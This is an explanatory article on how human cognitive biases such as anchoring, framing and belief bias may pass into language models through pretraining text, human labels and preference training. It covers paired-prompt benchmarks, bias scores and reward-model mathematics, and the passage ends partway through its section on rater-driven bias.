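# How human cognitive biases pass into AI systems through training data, labels and objectives

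## Cognitive bias, how it is measured in a model, and how a model is trained

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated standard of correctness. For example, an irrelevant number can pull people's estimates towards it (anchoring), and people can answer the same question differently when its wording changes (the framing effect). Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote and then from examples and ratings that people supplied. When researchers give these models the questions psychologists use to test people for biases, the models often make similar errors. Researchers disagree about whether the models inherited these errors from people and, if so, through which part of their training.

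The definition requires the departure to be systematic. Someone whose guesses scatter evenly around the truth is imprecise, not biased. The definition also requires a normative standard, a rule that fixes what the unbiased answer would be. For revising a belief given new evidence, the usual standard is Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that combines the prior belief with the strength of the evidence. For two wordings of the same question, the standard is that the answer should not change.

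### Errors against a standard

The research programme goes back to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *Judgment under uncertainty* (1974), they argued that people reduce the hard task of estimating probabilities and quantities to a few simpler operations, which they called heuristics. These heuristics usually work well but sometimes lead to severe and predictable mistakes.

In one of their experiments, people read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer. Some participants heard that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that it held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Bayes' rule, written in odds, says:

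odds after reading the sketch = odds before reading it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much better the sketch fits an engineer than a lawyer. Both conditions use the same sketch, so this ratio cancels when one condition's odds are divided by the other's, which should give (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.44. Participants gave essentially the same probabilities in both conditions, so the ratio of their odds was near 1. With no sketch, they used the group sizes correctly, answering 0.7 and 0.3. Given a sketch that carried no information about occupation, they answered 0.5 in both conditions.

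To detect bias, Tversky and Kahneman only needed to know how much the answers in two conditions should differ, not the right probability for any particular personality sketch. Tests of language models use the same method.

*Judgment under Uncertainty* also reports the classic demonstration of anchoring. The experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then asked them to estimate the percentage. Participants who had seen 10 gave a median estimate of 25, and those who had seen 65 gave 45. The spin carried no information about the United Nations, so the two medians should have matched. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

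Stereotypes, statistical bias and inductive bias are easy to confuse with cognitive bias. A stereotype is a generalised belief about a group of people. It can be accurate on average, but people make an error when they rely on it and ignore other evidence, as when they judge a shy, tidy man to be a librarian without considering that there are many more farmers than librarians. Statistical bias is the difference between the average of an estimate and the true value. It can be absent even when cognitive bias is present. In the wheel of fortune experiment, if the true percentage had been 35, the two groups' estimates, centred on 25 and 45, would together have averaged 35 and shown no statistical bias, even though the wheel had influenced both groups. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others. A program that sees 2, 4, 6 and predicts 8 has an inductive bias,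 since infinitely many rules fit those three numbers. A learner needs an inductive bias to go beyond its data, so having one is not in itself an error.

### Zero-sum thinking, in-group favouritism and hyperbolic discounting

Anchoring is easy to diagnose because the anchor is clearly irrelevant to the correct answer. For biases about other people and about time, the standard for an unbiased judgment has to be stated more carefully.

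Zero-sum thinking is treating one party's gain as another's loss when it is not. Suppose the owner of a bicycle would sell it for anything above 80 and a buyer would pay up to 120. At a price of 100, each comes out 20 ahead, so an onlooker who concludes that the seller's profit must be the buyer's loss is wrong. Whether this reasoning is an error depends on the actual payoffs. It would be correct for chess, or for the haggling over where between 80 and 120 the price should fall. A fair test therefore has to make clear that both parties can gain.

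In-group favouritism is treating members of one's own group better than outsiders. It is considered a bias when group membership has no bearing on the decision. This standard is a norm of impartiality rather than a theorem, and people can dispute how far it applies (few people expect a parent to be neutral between their own child and a stranger's). Experimenters avoid this difficulty by choosing cases where the group label has no obvious relevance, such as handing out a reward.

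Hyperbolic discounting is a pattern in how people value delayed rewards. A reward of size A that arrives after a delay D has the present value

V = A / (1 + kD)

where k sets how steeply value falls with time. Take k = 0.2 per day and a choice between 100 and a reward of 110 that arrives one day later:

| When the 100 arrives | Value of the 100 | Value of the 110, a day later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
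| Now | 100.0 | 91.7 | 100 |
| In 5 days | 50.0 | 50.0 | Indifferent |
| In 30 days | 14.3 | 15.3 | 110 |

Someone with these values plans today to wait for the 110 on day 31, but when day 30 comes they take the 100, even though they have learned nothing new. This preference reversal is the bias. Impatience alone is a matter of taste, and someone who discounts steeply can still be consistent. Under exponential discounting, the usual standard, each extra day of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor δ, so the person prefers the 110 whenever 1.1 × δ exceeds 1, however far off both rewards are. Under the hyperbolic formula, an extra day of delay reduces the reward's value by about 17% if that day is today, but by less than 3% if it is a month away.

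### The paired-prompt test and the bias score

Researchers test a model for such biases by writing two versions of a prompt that differ only in an element that should be irrelevant, then comparing the answers. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of 30,000 such pairs in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. In one of the anchoring items, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who must allocate a budget for promoting a new service package on social media. In the control version, the model chooses an allocation level from eleven options, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment version is identical except that it begins with the question "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?"

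A bias score turns the two answers into one number: the difference between them, normalised, with a sign that is positive when the model moved in the direction people move. The simplest version to work by hand comes from Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, which reuses items from the benchmark:

s = k × (T − C) / (n − 1)

C and T are the average option numbers that the model picks in the control and treatment versions, and n is the number of options. The sign k (unrelated to the k used in discounting) is +1 or −1, chosen so that a shift in the human direction gives a positive score. Suppose a model picks option 5 (40%) without the anchor and option 8 (70%) with it. Then s = (8 − 5) / 10 = +0.3. If the answer had stayed at option 5, the score would be zero. If the 87% anchor had lowered the answer to option 3, the score would be −0.2. A score reliably below zero over many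 items is a reversed bias, meaning that the irrelevant element shifts the model's answers in the opposite direction to the human bias.

Malberg and colleagues normalise differently. The most common form of their score divides the difference between the two answers by the larger answer. If the answers are option numbers and a move towards the anchor counts as positive, the example scores 3/8, or about 0.38. On this formula, a three-step move scores 0.75 from option 1 to option 4 but 0.27 from option 8 to option 11, while Kraishan's formula gives 0.3 for both. Scores from different studies are therefore not directly comparable, and a lower average in one study need not mean that its models are less biased.

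Malberg and colleagues started with a chart of 188 biases, ranked them by how often management publications mention them, and kept 30 that they could test. They combined 25 industry groups with eight managerial positions each to get 200 scenarios, and made five variants of every bias in every scenario. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the scenarios and filled most of the gaps in the templates. A manual check of 300 items found three with flaws that could affect the test. They then tested 20 models from eight developers, all versions released in 2024, and reversed the order of the answer options in half the tests so that a tendency to pick the first option would not be mistaken for the bias being tested.

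Two of the running examples are among the 30, and their tests swap an element rather than add one. For in-group bias, the model decides which of two candidates receives a reward. The first candidate belongs to the model's assigned group in one version, and the second does in the other. The model shows the bias if it chooses the member of its own group both times. For hyperbolic discounting, one version offers a small reward now or a larger one later, and the other moves both far into the future. The model shows the bias only if it chooses the smaller reward in the first version and the larger one in the second, which is the reversal in the table above. The benchmark has no test of zero-sum thinking.

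Most of the average scores were positive. Anchoring averaged 0.39 across the models, ranging from −0.05 for the small WizardLM-2 7B to 0.67 for Claude 3 Haiku. In-group bias averaged 0.41 and hyperbolic discounting 0.24. Two biases, the status-quo bias and the disposition effect (selling winning investments while holding on to losing ones), were strongly negative. A baseline that picked options at random had signed scores averaging about zero, as expected, but its average absolute score was 0.54, higher than that of any real model. The signed average is therefore the safer measure, because erratic answers can look like strong bias when the sign is dropped.

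Kraishan ran 30 of the benchmark's items, five for each of six biases, on seven models released in 2025 or later, and sampled every prompt ten times to average out chance variation in single answers. Anchoring was positive in all seven models, with a mean of +0.163. Framing had averaged +0.41 in the 2024 models but was reliably reversed in the newer ones, at −0.336. The newer models, the repeated sampling and the small set of items could each account for part of the change, and Kraishan's data cannot separate their effects.

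Other researchers vary the design. *CogBias* (2026) compares a high anchor with a low one, as in the wheel of fortune experiment. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) makes no comparison and instead scores each answer 1 if it is fully biased, 0.5 if it is ambiguous and 0 if it is normative. Unlike the paired test, this method requires the person writing the item to know the right answer. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) presents the same number either as the output of a random generator or as a figure from a reliable source. A reliable figure is evidence, so moving towards it is not a mistake. A model could take a question about 87% in a budget discussion as a hint of this kind, which is one of several reasons to be unsure what bias scores measure.

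### How developers train a language model

Developers train a language model in stages, and each stage starts from the weights (the model's adjustable internal numbers) that the previous one produced. Human judgement enters each stage in a different form.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A p of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3, and a p of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. The loss depends only on how well the model predicts what the writer put next, not on whether the text is true or well reasoned. Human judgement enters through what the writers believed, got wrong or chose to mention, and through developers' choices about which text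 to keep.

A pretrained model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. In instruction tuning, developers teach it to do so by training it on example instructions with suitable answers, usually with the same next-token loss. The answers reflect the judgement of the people who write or select them. If another model writes the answers, they indirectly reflect the judgement of the people who shaped that model.

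Preference training then moves the model towards answers that raters prefer. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to one prompt and pick the better. The developers fit a reward model to these choices, a second network that gives each answer a score r, typically so that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, raters should be equally likely to prefer either one. If answer A scores one point higher, they should prefer it about 73% of the time. The language model is then trained to produce high-scoring answers, generally with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Some methods skip the reward model and learn from the comparisons directly. In both cases, the human raters judge whole answers. If they prefer confident answers to accurate ones, the scores will reflect that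 preference. AI raters can replace human ones, but they apply principles that people wrote, and their own training also influences their ratings.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces the rater with a program, which compares the model's solution to a mathematics problem with the known result, or runs its code against a set of tests, and rewards success. Developers rely on this stage to produce reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People still choose the problems and write the answer keys, but personal taste doesn't determine whether a given answer earns the reward. Some questions, such as what share of a budget to spend on promotion, have no answer key, so this training can affect the model's judgement on them only indirectly, through habits of reasoning that carry over from checkable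 problems.

In practice developers repeat and blend these stages. A bias score from a finished model is the product of all of them at once.

### Four explanations

Malberg and colleagues thought it likely that human biases enter models through training, without testing how. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey of the literature, trace cognitive biases in models to the pretraining text, to the architecture, and to raters whose own biases RLHF amplifies. Adding the training objective as a possible source in its own right gives four explanations:

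- Human writing carries the marks of human error, and a model that learns to predict the writing takes in the error as part of its learned prior, the expectations it brings to a question before it weighs the evidence in the prompt.
- The people who write example answers and rate outputs favour biased answers, and the model learns to give them.
- The quantity that training maximises favours the biased behaviour by itself, so that a learner would acquire it even from data free of human error.
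- Nothing passed from people to the model, and the resemblance comes from somewhere else, such as the architecture, a reasonable response to limited information, or the design of the test.

The first two accounts describe transmission, in which a bias in people causes the same bias in a trained system. A bias learned from text should already be measurable at the end of pretraining and should change when the text changes. A bias learned from labels should appear or grow during instruction tuning or preference training, and should follow the leanings of the particular raters. If the objective causes the bias, the bias should also appear in systems trained on the same objective without human data, and should weaken when developers change the objective but not the data. If nothing was inherited, models should err on different items from people or, as with framing in Kraishan's seven models, in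 the opposite direction.

A bias can have more than one cause. A model might learn a weak tendency from text, which ratings then strengthen. This would be amplification, where a trained system shows a bias more strongly than the human data it learned from. Different biases, such as anchoring and in-group favouritism, may also have different origins, and a remedy aimed at the wrong stage of training could leave the bias unchanged.

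## The view that models absorb bias from human text

The case for inheritance from text starts with the pretraining loss, which is lowest when a model predicts what people wrote, regular mistakes included.

### Why a perfect learner reproduces its writers' errors

Averaged over all the tokens in the text, the pretraining loss is called cross-entropy. Imagine many passages that reach the same point, such as an estimate that follows an irrelevant number. Suppose that 60% of the writers go on to give the biased answer and 40% the correct one. A model that assigns probability q to the biased answer then has an average loss at this point of

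L(q) = −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.693 at q = 0.5, 0.984 at q = 0.9 and 0.673 at q = 0.6, which is the minimum. A model that refused to predict the error, with q near zero, would have an enormous loss. The same holds for any set of possible continuations, because cross-entropy splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

H(P), the entropy of the text, measures how unpredictable the writing is, and the model cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q) measures how far the model's probabilities Q are from the frequencies P in the text, and it is zero only when the two are equal. A model that learns perfectly therefore produces each error as often as the writers of the text do.

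The argument also applies to the paired-prompt test. If writers give higher estimates after a high number than after a low one, a model that matches both sets of estimates also matches the gap between them. A bias score measures that gap.

How the model picks its answer also affects what users see. Sampling raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the model uses its learned probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the more likely answers, and in the limit as T approaches 0, the model always gives the most likely one.

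| Biased answer's share in the text | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Always the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 0% |

At temperature 0.5, for example, the 60% becomes 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. A model can thus show a bias more often than the people it learned from without any contribution from raters or from a faulty objective. The lower row shows the reverse: if only a minority of writers make an error, a low temperature hides it. (The percentages hold for answers one token long. In longer answers the temperature acts on each token in turn, and the totals come out differently.)

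Real models only approximate the perfect learner. Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, measured how closely BERT matched its training data. BERT is an early language model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. They took a sentence, hid one randomly chosen token, let BERT replace it, and repeated this until the result no longer depended on the starting sentence. They then compared 5,000 resulting sentences with sentences from Wikipedia and the book collection BERT had learned from. The frequency ranks of words correlated at 0.75 between the two sets, and at 0.83 for words that occurred more than ten times. Grammatical constructions also appeared at similar rates, although BERT used slightly too many nouns and too few verbs and prepositions. Some of its sentences were nonsense, such as one about a girl who grew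 up with "three sisters and ten sisters". BERT reproduced the frequencies of words and constructions well, but these are easier to reproduce than the frequencies of errors in judgement.

### Learned priors and the kind of text a prompt resembles

Few prompts repeat a passage from the training data, so a model has to work out which of the texts it has seen are relevant. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, treated this as a problem in probability. They wanted to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt while its weights stay fixed. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 continues with "Polish". On their account, pretraining teaches a model to infer what kind of document it is reading, because this helps it predict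 later sentences. The examples in the prompt resemble short biographies, in which a nationality often follows a name. Summing over every kind of text c that could have produced the prompt gives

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | c, prompt) × P(c | prompt)

The second factor comes from Bayes' rule. It combines how common each kind of text was in pretraining, which is part of the learned prior, with how well that kind of text fits the prompt.

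Applied to bias, the formula shows how the wording of a question could change the answer. Suppose 80% of the texts on some topic are casual and give the biased answer 70% of the time, while the other 20% are careful and give it 20% of the time. Overall, 60% of the texts are biased, as in the earlier example. Now suppose the prompt contains a phrase that is more common in careful writing:

| How much likelier the phrase is in careful text | Probability that the text is casual | Biased answer at temperature 1 | Likeliest answer |
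|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 80% | 60% | Biased |
| 4 times | 50% | 45% | Correct |
| 16 times | 20% | 30% | Correct |

A model that always gives the most likely answer would switch from always giving the biased answer to always giving the correct one because of a single phrase irrelevant to the question.

Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a model's predictions approach the best possible accuracy as the number of examples in the prompt grows. The proof assumes that the model has learned the pretraining distribution exactly. They also trained small models on about 10 million tokens of artificial text, generated from five sets of rules for moving from one token to the next. The models learned from examples in the prompt, and did better with more and longer examples. They failed to learn this way when the training text came from only one set of rules, and also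 when the prompts followed rules absent from training. If large models work the same way, a prompt can only call up patterns that the training text contained.

The experiments also showed a limit of the argument from the loss. A 16-layer transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and an LSTM, an older type of network, predicted one version of the artificial text almost equally well, with losses of 1.33 and 1.35. But on the prompts, the transformer was right 85% of the time and the LSTM 96%. The prompts strung together unrelated examples, so they did not resemble the training documents. On such unfamiliar input, which bias tests often use too, a model's answers depend on its architecture as well as its training text.

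### Belief bias in syllogisms

The best-studied case of a prior that overrides reasoning is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Suppose all students read, and some people who read write essays. It does not follow that some students write essays, since the essay writers could all be non-students, but people often accept this argument. Far fewer accept the same form of argument when the second premise is that some people who read are professors and the conclusion is that some students are professors.

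Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave syllogisms to people and to several models, including DeepMind's Chinchilla, Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They wrote new syllogisms so that the models could not have memorised the answers. People and all the models were more accurate when belief and logic pointed to the same answer, and their main error was to call an argument valid because its conclusion was believable. Syllogisms that people found hard tended to be hard for the models too, even among those of the same type, and the models were less confident on the syllogisms that took people longer.

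In Bayesian terms, a believable conclusion raises the prior probability that an argument is valid, and the argument's form is the evidence. Suppose an argument is invalid, and the prior odds of validity are 4 to 1 if its conclusion is believable and 1 to 4 if it is not. If a model can only partly follow the logic, so that the form favours "invalid" by 3 to 1, it gives "valid" a probability of 57% when the conclusion is believable and 8% when it is not. If the logic is easy and the form favours "invalid" by 20 to 1, these probabilities fall to 17% and 1%. Belief should therefore have a larger effect on hard problems than on easy ones.

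Lampinen and colleagues found this pattern. Their easiest task asked what follows from a statement such as "puddles are bigger than seas", and whether the statement was believable had no statistically significant effect on accuracy for people or models. Their hardest task was the Wason selection task, in which participants decide which cards to turn over to check a rule. If the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other, and the cards show D, F, 3 and 7, the correct choice is D and 7. Most people choose D and 3. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show drinks and ages. The models also did better with realistic rules, though the advantage was only marginally significant for two of the five models.

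However, the models' mistakes on this task differed from people's. The models were less likely than people to pick the two cards named in the rule, which is the typical human error, and more likely to pick a card that fails the rule's "if" part, such as the F. If they were simply copying human answers, their mistakes should resemble people's. The comparison is not decisive, because which errors the models made depended partly on how the researchers scored their answers.

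Lampinen and colleagues proposed two ways that models could get belief bias from text. Models might copy faulty inferences that people wrote down. Or, because most text is believable, they might learn to expect believable conclusions, which improves prediction even if no writer ever reasoned badly. Only copying is transmission in the strict sense, because it is the only case where people's errors cause the model's errors. In the other case, people and models would develop the same habit separately, because both learn about a world in which believable statements are usually true. Researchers cannot distinguish the two explanations from these experiments. They would have to change the training text, for example by removing the faulty arguments and keeping the believable statements.

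Later models vary widely. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compares the accuracy of 14 models on syllogisms where logic and belief agree with their accuracy where the two conflict. Twelve were more accurate when they agreed, and the average gap across all 14 was 10.8 percentage points. Some of the results were:

| Model | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict | Gap (points) |
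|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | 31.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% | 7.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% | 1.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% | 0.8 |

The gap nearly disappears in models that solve almost every syllogism. This fits the Bayesian account, in which strong evidence outweighs the prior, but these syllogisms are too easy to show whether such models still have the prior. Researchers are still working on belief bias. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition that ranked systems on 960 syllogisms by accuracy divided by 1 + ln(1 + CE), where CE is the size of the content effect. A CE of 1 cuts a system's score by about 40%.

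### Reading a prior from a chain of answers

A single answer from a model reflects both its prior and the evidence in the prompt, which makes the prior hard to isolate. Cognitive scientists had already faced this problem with people and addressed it with iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the output of the one before. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analysed chains in which each learner applies Bayes' rule to the previous learner's data, picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its posterior probability, and produces data for the next learner. If all the learners share the same prior, each hypothesis eventually appears with a frequency equal to its prior probability, whatever the first learner believed.

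A chain with two hypotheses shows why. Every learner starts with a prior of 0.7 for hypothesis A and 0.3 for hypothesis B. A learner who holds A produces the observation "a" 80% of the time and "b" 20% of the time, and a learner who holds B does the opposite. By Bayes' rule, the next learner's probability for A is

- after seeing "a": (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.903
- after seeing "b": (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.368

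If the current learner holds A, the next one holds A with probability 0.8 × 0.903 + 0.2 × 0.368 = 0.796. If the current learner holds B, the probability is 0.2 × 0.903 + 0.8 × 0.368 = 0.475. In a chain that starts with B, the probability of A is 0.475 after one step, 0.628 after two, 0.677 after three and 0.693 after four. It settles at 0.7, because 0.7 × 0.796 + 0.3 × 0.475 = 0.7. More reliable observations would slow this process but not change the end point.

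Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, confirmed the prediction with people who learned mathematical functions from one another's answers. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied the method to GPT-4. To find its prior for how long men live, they told it a man's current age and asked what age he would reach. They drew the next man's age at random between 1 and GPT-4's prediction and asked again, for 12 rounds in each of 100 chains. They did the same for five other everyday quantities, including film running times and cake baking times, and for coin flips and how strongly a protein affects a gene.

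GPT-4's priors looked much like those earlier experiments had found in people. The most common values matched for all six everyday quantities, though the overall shapes sometimes differed. Zhu and Griffiths compared the priors by eye because the human results were available only as published graphs. They also tested whether GPT-4's prior for causes that promote an effect could predict its answers to new questions. The predictions correlated with the answers at 0.86, barely better than the 0.85 from a prior that treats all causal strengths as equally likely.

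GPT-4 and people differed most clearly on the lengths of Pharaohs' reigns. People overestimate these because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt, whereas GPT-4 gave more realistic figures, probably because most text about Egypt comes from people who had looked up the dates. The cross-entropy argument concerns what people write, which can be more accurate than what they would guess on the spot. For the same reason, many errors that psychologists find in the laboratory may rarely appear in text.

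### Whether the chain reveals a prior

The method depends on the model choosing answers in proportion to their posterior probability. If each learner in the two-hypothesis chain instead always picks the more likely hypothesis, it chooses A after "a" and B after "b", and the chain settles at 0.5. A researcher who took 0.5 as the prior would be wrong, because the prior is still 0.7.

Cui and Yu (2025) raised an objection of this kind to the coin-flip experiment in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*. Zhu and Griffiths showed GPT-4 the results of ten flips, asked how many heads to expect in another 100, and used the prediction to generate the next ten flips. Repeating these steps produced chains that ended up near all heads or all tails, which matched human results and looked like a prior belief that coins are heavily biased. Cui and Yu pointed out that a model with no prior would produce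 the same pattern. Such a model might repeat the observed proportion, answering 70 after seeing seven heads in ten. The proportion would then vary randomly until a set of ten flips came up all heads or all tails, after which it could never change.

Cui and Yu varied the starting point of the chains to test whether a model samples from a posterior or repeats proportions. Chains that sample from a posterior should end at the same distribution wherever they begin, whereas if a model repeats proportions, the share of its chains that end at all heads equals the share of heads at the start. GPT-4o mini behaved like a model that repeats proportions. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled around an even coin from every starting point, and Llama 3.1 70B settled towards tails. For life expectancy, all six models tested reached similar distributions from every starting point. The objection is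 therefore strong for coin flips but weak for life expectancy. Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4, so its coin-flip result is in doubt but not refuted.

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, avoided chains and the assumption that models reason in a Bayesian way. They worked from the probabilities that a model assigns to a fixed set of answers, and described them as

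observed log-odds = prior log-odds + evidence in the prompt + noise

They then chose questions whose prompts contained no useful evidence. One asked how far each letter had been shifted along the alphabet to encode a message, but the "message" was a random string. All 26 shifts were equally plausible, yet each of the three small models they tested (two versions of Google's Gemma 3 and one of Meta's Llama 3.2) clearly favoured some over others. Gemma 3 4B strongly preferred a single shift, perhaps because text about ciphers so often describes Caesar's shift of three. The model could acquire this preference without people making any error.

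Cheng and colleagues also used questions about social groups from the BBQ benchmark, choosing those where the story gives too little information to answer and the correct response is "unknown". Gemma 3 4B had similar bias scores for disability and religion, but for different reasons. On disability, it gave "unknown" a low probability and divided most of the rest between the stereotyped answer and its opposite. On religion, it gave "unknown" most of the probability, and more of the small remainder to the stereotyped answer than to its opposite. The two biases would need different corrections, since the main fault on disability is overconfidence.

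It is less clear whether the method explains the model's preferences. With the evidence term set to zero, the estimated prior is the average of the model's log-odds across the prompts, pulled slightly towards equal odds. This describes the model's answers in more detail than a single score does, but it does not show where the preferences came from. Cheng and colleagues did not compare the priors with the training text or with people's answers. Zhu and Griffiths wrote that it remains unclear how models acquire human-like priors from text.

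Part of a prior may come from the learner itself. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) had pairs of people, pairs of Llama 3 70B models, and mixed pairs learn an invented vocabulary for coloured shapes and use it to communicate. All three kinds of pair developed words that worked, but the models' vocabularies were less varied and more often used one word for several meanings. Llama had learned from a vast amount of human text, yet its inductive biases differed from people's.

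Such differences could grow as developers train models on text written by earlier models, which also forms a chain of learners. Ren and colleagues (2024) proved that if in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference, repeated learning from a model's own output steadily strengthens the biases in the model's prior. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) tests this idea by retraining models' weights on natural language, and finds less regular changes, with some features of the language rising and falling over the generations. In either case, a bias that began in human writing could end up at a level not found in any human text.

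### Text also contains corrections

The main weakness of the text account is that people write about biases as well as showing them. Pretraining data includes psychology papers on anchoring, statistics textbooks that warn against ignoring base rates, and many explanations of the Wason task. A perfect learner would reproduce these too. In the earlier example with casual and careful writing, the rate of biased answers fell from 60% to 30% as the prompt came to resemble careful writing, even though the training text stayed the same. The account does not predict which kind of text a model will imitate for a given prompt.

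The view that models absorb bias from human text can explain almost any positive bias score after the fact. A defender can say that the prompt resembled ordinary writing if a model shows anchoring, or that it resembled a textbook if the model does not. Reversed biases are harder to explain, because a mixture of biased and correct answers gives a score between zero and the human level, not below zero. To explain the reversed framing effect that Kraishan found in newer models, a defender would have to add that some writers overcorrect, or that the two wordings call up different kinds of text.

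The account makes firmer predictions about models that have had only pretraining. Their answers at temperature 1 should contain an error about as often as comparable passages in the training data do. Counting those passages is difficult because someone must first decide which ones are comparable to the prompt, and the account gives no criterion beyond the model's inference. A bias that came from the pretraining text should also persist when developers change the data used in later training.

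## The view that human labels and ratings teach the bias

People label data for classifiers, write sample answers for language models and compare the models' outputs. If their judgements are biased, a system trained on them can learn the bias even when the rest of its data doesn't contain it.

### From biased labels to a biased classifier

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, traced how a small error of judgement passed from people to an image classifier and then to other people. They showed 50 participants arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Every face was a blend of a sad and a happy expression in known proportions, so each array had a correct answer. Half the arrays were sad on average, but participants classified 53.08% of all the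 arrays as sad. Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on the participants' 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays, half of which were sad. The network classified 65.33% of the 300 as sad.

As a control, they trained the same network on the correct answers, and the bias almost vanished. Two artificial sets of labels showed why the network had exaggerated the participants' bias, given here in percentage points above 50% sad:

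| Training labels | Labels: accuracy | Labels: bias | Network: accuracy | Network: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 | 96% | 1 |
| Correct answers, 3% switched to "sad" | 97% | 3 | 94% | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 66% | 15 |
| Random answers with a slight excess of "sad" | 50% | 3 | 50% | 50 |

When the labels are random, the network cannot predict them from the faces, so it makes the fewest mistakes by always giving the more common label. When the labels are reliable, it can predict nearly all of them from the faces, and a small excess of "sad" labels stays small. The participants' answers fall in between, and the network trained on them was slightly more accurate than the participants but five times as biased. A language model that always gives its most likely answer amplifies a bias in much the same way.

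Another 50 people then did the task, first alone and then with the network's answer shown after each of their own. Alone, they called 49.9% of arrays sad. When they worked with the network, they called 56.3% sad on average in their own first answers, and 61.44% in the last of six blocks. The bias did not grow in a parallel chain made up only of people. Participants who had studied the first group's answers called 54.8% of new arrays sad, not significantly different from the first group, and the people who then saw those participants' answers stayed near their own baseline. Each group in these comparisons had about 50 people, out of 1,401 in the whole series of experiments. A network trained on the answers of people who had worked with the first one would start from a larger bias.

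This network could have acquired the bias only from its labels. A chatbot's raters, by contrast, judge a model that pretraining has already shaped.

### How a rating habit becomes part of the reward

A comparison between two answers records which one a rater chose, but not why. Developers usually turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, the formula given earlier. Suppose raters see many pairs of equally good answers and choose the longer one 60% of the time. If d is the extra reward for the longer answer, the average loss is

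L(d) = −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

The loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6, which gives d = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. The reward model therefore scores the longer answer 0.405 higher, the same margin it would give a real improvement that 60% of raters preferred.

The developers then train the language model to maximise reward, minus a penalty of weight β on its KL divergence from the starting model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard solution:

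new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(reward / β)

For two equally good answers, training therefore multiplies the odds of the longer one by e^(0.405/β). If the model started with an even split:

| Penalty weight β | Odds multiplied by | Share of longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% |

With a weight of 1, the model gives the longer answer as often as the raters preferred it. With a weight of 0.1, it almost always gives the longer answer, although four raters in ten preferred the shorter one. The raters determine the direction of the change and the objective determines its size, so this view overlaps with the view that the objective causes the bias.

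The bonus for length can also outweigh quality. Suppose raters choose the better of two equally long answers 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.201, and the effects of length and quality add. If the worse answer is longer, its reward is 0.205 higher. With β = 0.1, a model that initially gave the two answers equally often would end up giving the worse one 89% of the time.

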